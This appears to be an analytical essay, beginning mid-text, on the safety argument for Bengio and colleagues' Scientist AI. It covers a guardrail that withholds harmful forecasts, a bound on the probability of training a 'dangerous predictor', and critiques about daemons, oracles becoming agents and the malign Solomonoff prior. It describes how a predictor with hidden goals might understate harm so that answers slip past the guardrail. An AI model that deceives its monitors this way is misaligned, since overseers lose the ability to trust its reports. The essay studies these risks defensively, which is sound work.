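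If the probability of a run is 5% when nobody publishes a forecast, publishing a forecast of 99% raises the log-odds of a run by about 7.5, and publishing a forecast of 5% leaves them unchanged. This check, called the guardrail, would block the first forecast and allow the second if the threshold were 1.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the log-odds of H above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. To get many harmful answers past the guardrail, such a predictor would generally have to underestimate the harm they would do. They then prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces one:

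P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that the predictors in a band are about equally far from the correct probabilities overall. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion at every step of training.

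The proof is short. If the share of dangerous predictors in every band is at most C × R, the share across all the bands is too. But if C were a trillion in this example, the limit would be 1 and would rule out nothing. The wider safety argument therefore depends on several assumptions:

1. Dangerous predictors are very rare in every band before training.
2. Training does not greatly increase their share of any band. Consequence invariance is the main reason for expecting this.
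3. Nobody has chosen the initial weights or the data to produce harmful predictions.
4. A perfect Predictor with the guardrail would be safe over the whole period of use. Many answers could each pass the guardrail but together do serious harm.

According to the paper, nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows which two quantities would have to be small.

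### Rare predictors and what training finds

Bengio argues that R is small because causing a difficult harm takes many coordinated steps. In his talk he illustrated this with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, and a game takes about 100 moves per player, someone playing at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of making a good enough move every time. He concludes that predictors capable of steering toward a difficult goal occupy an exponentially small volume of the space of all predictors.

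The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a mental-health chatbot whose replies go through the guardrail. Suppose that seriously harming 100 healthy users would take 100 wrongly approved replies to each, or 10,000 mistakes in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

However, training doesn't sample networks at random. Networks that play Go well are extremely rare among all possible networks, yet engineers routinely train them because training rewards winning. A small volume is therefore reassuring only if nothing in training leads toward it.

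Bengio and colleagues accept this, which is why the theorem includes C, but they reply that no training signal points toward harm and that the errors a dangerous predictor needs would raise its loss. This answers the comparison with Go well, but it is less convincing about the size of R, because many errors can have a single cause. If the Predictor learned to treat any calm conversation as safe, it might wrongly approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors learned that rule, the share would be 1%, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

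The paper says that its theorem does not assume independent errors. It also acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, which are changes to a predictor that hardly affect its loss.

Training could also produce a search because searching improves predictions, as the chess network's look-ahead did. That search would make the Predictor dangerous only if the Predictor also gave false estimates of harm. But training would penalize a sub-agent only slightly if it was accurate on common questions and wrong only on rare ones. Such a sub-agent is what Christiano calls a "downstream" daemon, which performs well as a means to something else.

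Bengio and colleagues offer several defences against this risk. Questions about harm must make up a meaningful share of training, so that training would penalise errors on them heavily. The Predictor has no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. It can also break an answer into a chain of statements in ordinary language and give each one a probability, so a false conclusion should conflict with some of the steps. They admit that a network might encode beliefs it cannot put into words, and that their design only partly solves this problem.

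### Is an oracle already an agent?

Readers of a post announcing the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought the paper's proposal drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. One said he could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and that calling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications" would make it a chess-playing agent without any change to the model.

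Another commenter replied that whether a system is an agent depends on how it selects its outputs. An oracle only answers questions. Unlike an agent, it should give the same answer whatever people plan to do with the answer, as the route planner does when it keeps showing the ring road. The exception is when giving the answer could change whether it is true. By this standard, the classifier doesn't become an agent when someone plays its moves, though the classifier and the player together might be one.

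The same commenter described a spectrum of training methods. At one end, a system takes many actions a second for years and is rewarded according to a company's stock price. Training language models with rewards for completed tasks is several steps down from that. At the other end, training scores each output directly and ignores the output's effects. The commenter thought an agent was almost certain to arise at the first end and much less likely to at the other, but did not rule out one arising there by accident.

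A third participant pointed out that training without rewards for results might need much more computing power to reach the same ability. If the extra computing power made agents more likely, it could offset some of the benefit. Nobody in the discussion knew how large this effect would be.

The critic also thought that people could accidentally build an agent from an oracle if its answers regularly affected the world. Someone who asks an oracle what code to put in a robot, and then installs it, gives the oracle's answer a lot of influence. Bengio and colleagues agree that a system can be an agent even if its Predictor is not. The 2025 proposal describes how to make such a system by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. Fornasiere and colleagues would prevent this in a public version by accepting only factual questions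 and refusing questions about how agents would behave, but these restrictions work only while the operator enforces them.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 version of Scientist AI avoids part of this problem because its Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own published answers. This gives the Predictor some of the knowledge an agent would need, so the safety argument depends more on training never rewarding the use of that knowledge.

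### Agents inside the hypotheses

Paul Christiano argued that even a perfect Bayesian predictor might give weight to hypotheses that themselves contain agents. The argument usually concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealised set of initial weights that covers every possible computer program and favours short ones.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains how this could happen. The shortest program that predicts some person's behaviour might describe a simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, rather than describing our universe directly. If those inhabitants wanted to influence people who relied on the predictor, they could change its predictions by altering their simulation.

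Suppose a program that describes our universe directly takes 1,000 bits, and one that describes the simpler universe and locates the simulation inside it takes 997. If each extra bit halves a program's weight, the second program gets eight times the weight of the first. If these were the only two programs and both fitted all the past data, the second would have 89% of the total weight in the prediction. The inhabitants could keep their simulation accurate for years and then change one important answer.

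Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can represent malicious agents without being one. If a theory containing such an agent came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain its answers. The theory should also predict the harm the agent would do, so the guardrail would withhold answers.

This reply works if the theory predicts the harm openly. In Christiano's argument, however, the agents inside the theory help determine the predictions, so they could make a harmful action appear safe. This wouldn't count as a danger under the theorem, which measures harm using the probabilities that a perfect Predictor would give. In this case, those probabilities would be misleading. The paper says that its guarantee is relative to these probabilities, and that whether a perfect Predictor would recognise the relevant hazards is a separate question.

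Limited computing power gives some protection. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that theories requiring a lot of unnecessary computation would be at a great disadvantage, because a network with limited resources would predict the data poorly when using them. Simulating another universe is an extreme case. But this protection could weaken as computers improve, whereas Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make their design safer.

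### What the safety case leaves out

The argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It excludes deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the Predictor, interactions between several Predictors, and uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, an assumption that would be wrong if the Predictor stayed silent about a bank that was about to fail anyway.

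Agents built on top of the Predictor are excluded too, which is a large gap because many customers want agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now working on agentic extensions. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but the 2026 paper does not show this. An agent that chose its actions using the Predictor's forecasts would have a goal, and its safety would depend on that goal and on the guardrail.

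The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It suggests training many networks from different random starting points, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous predictors. Finding many in a group would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare at that level of loss, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling random networks would reveal little about networks with low loss, because a random network almost never predicts well. The paper suggests that methods from statistical physics might help.

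They also suggest checking whether anything that guides training, such as the size of its updates, helps to identify dangerous predictors among networks with similar loss. If so, training could be accidentally making dangerous predictors more common. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried the methods it relies on for the world model only with short theories in narrow subjects, using networks much smaller than the leading AI models.
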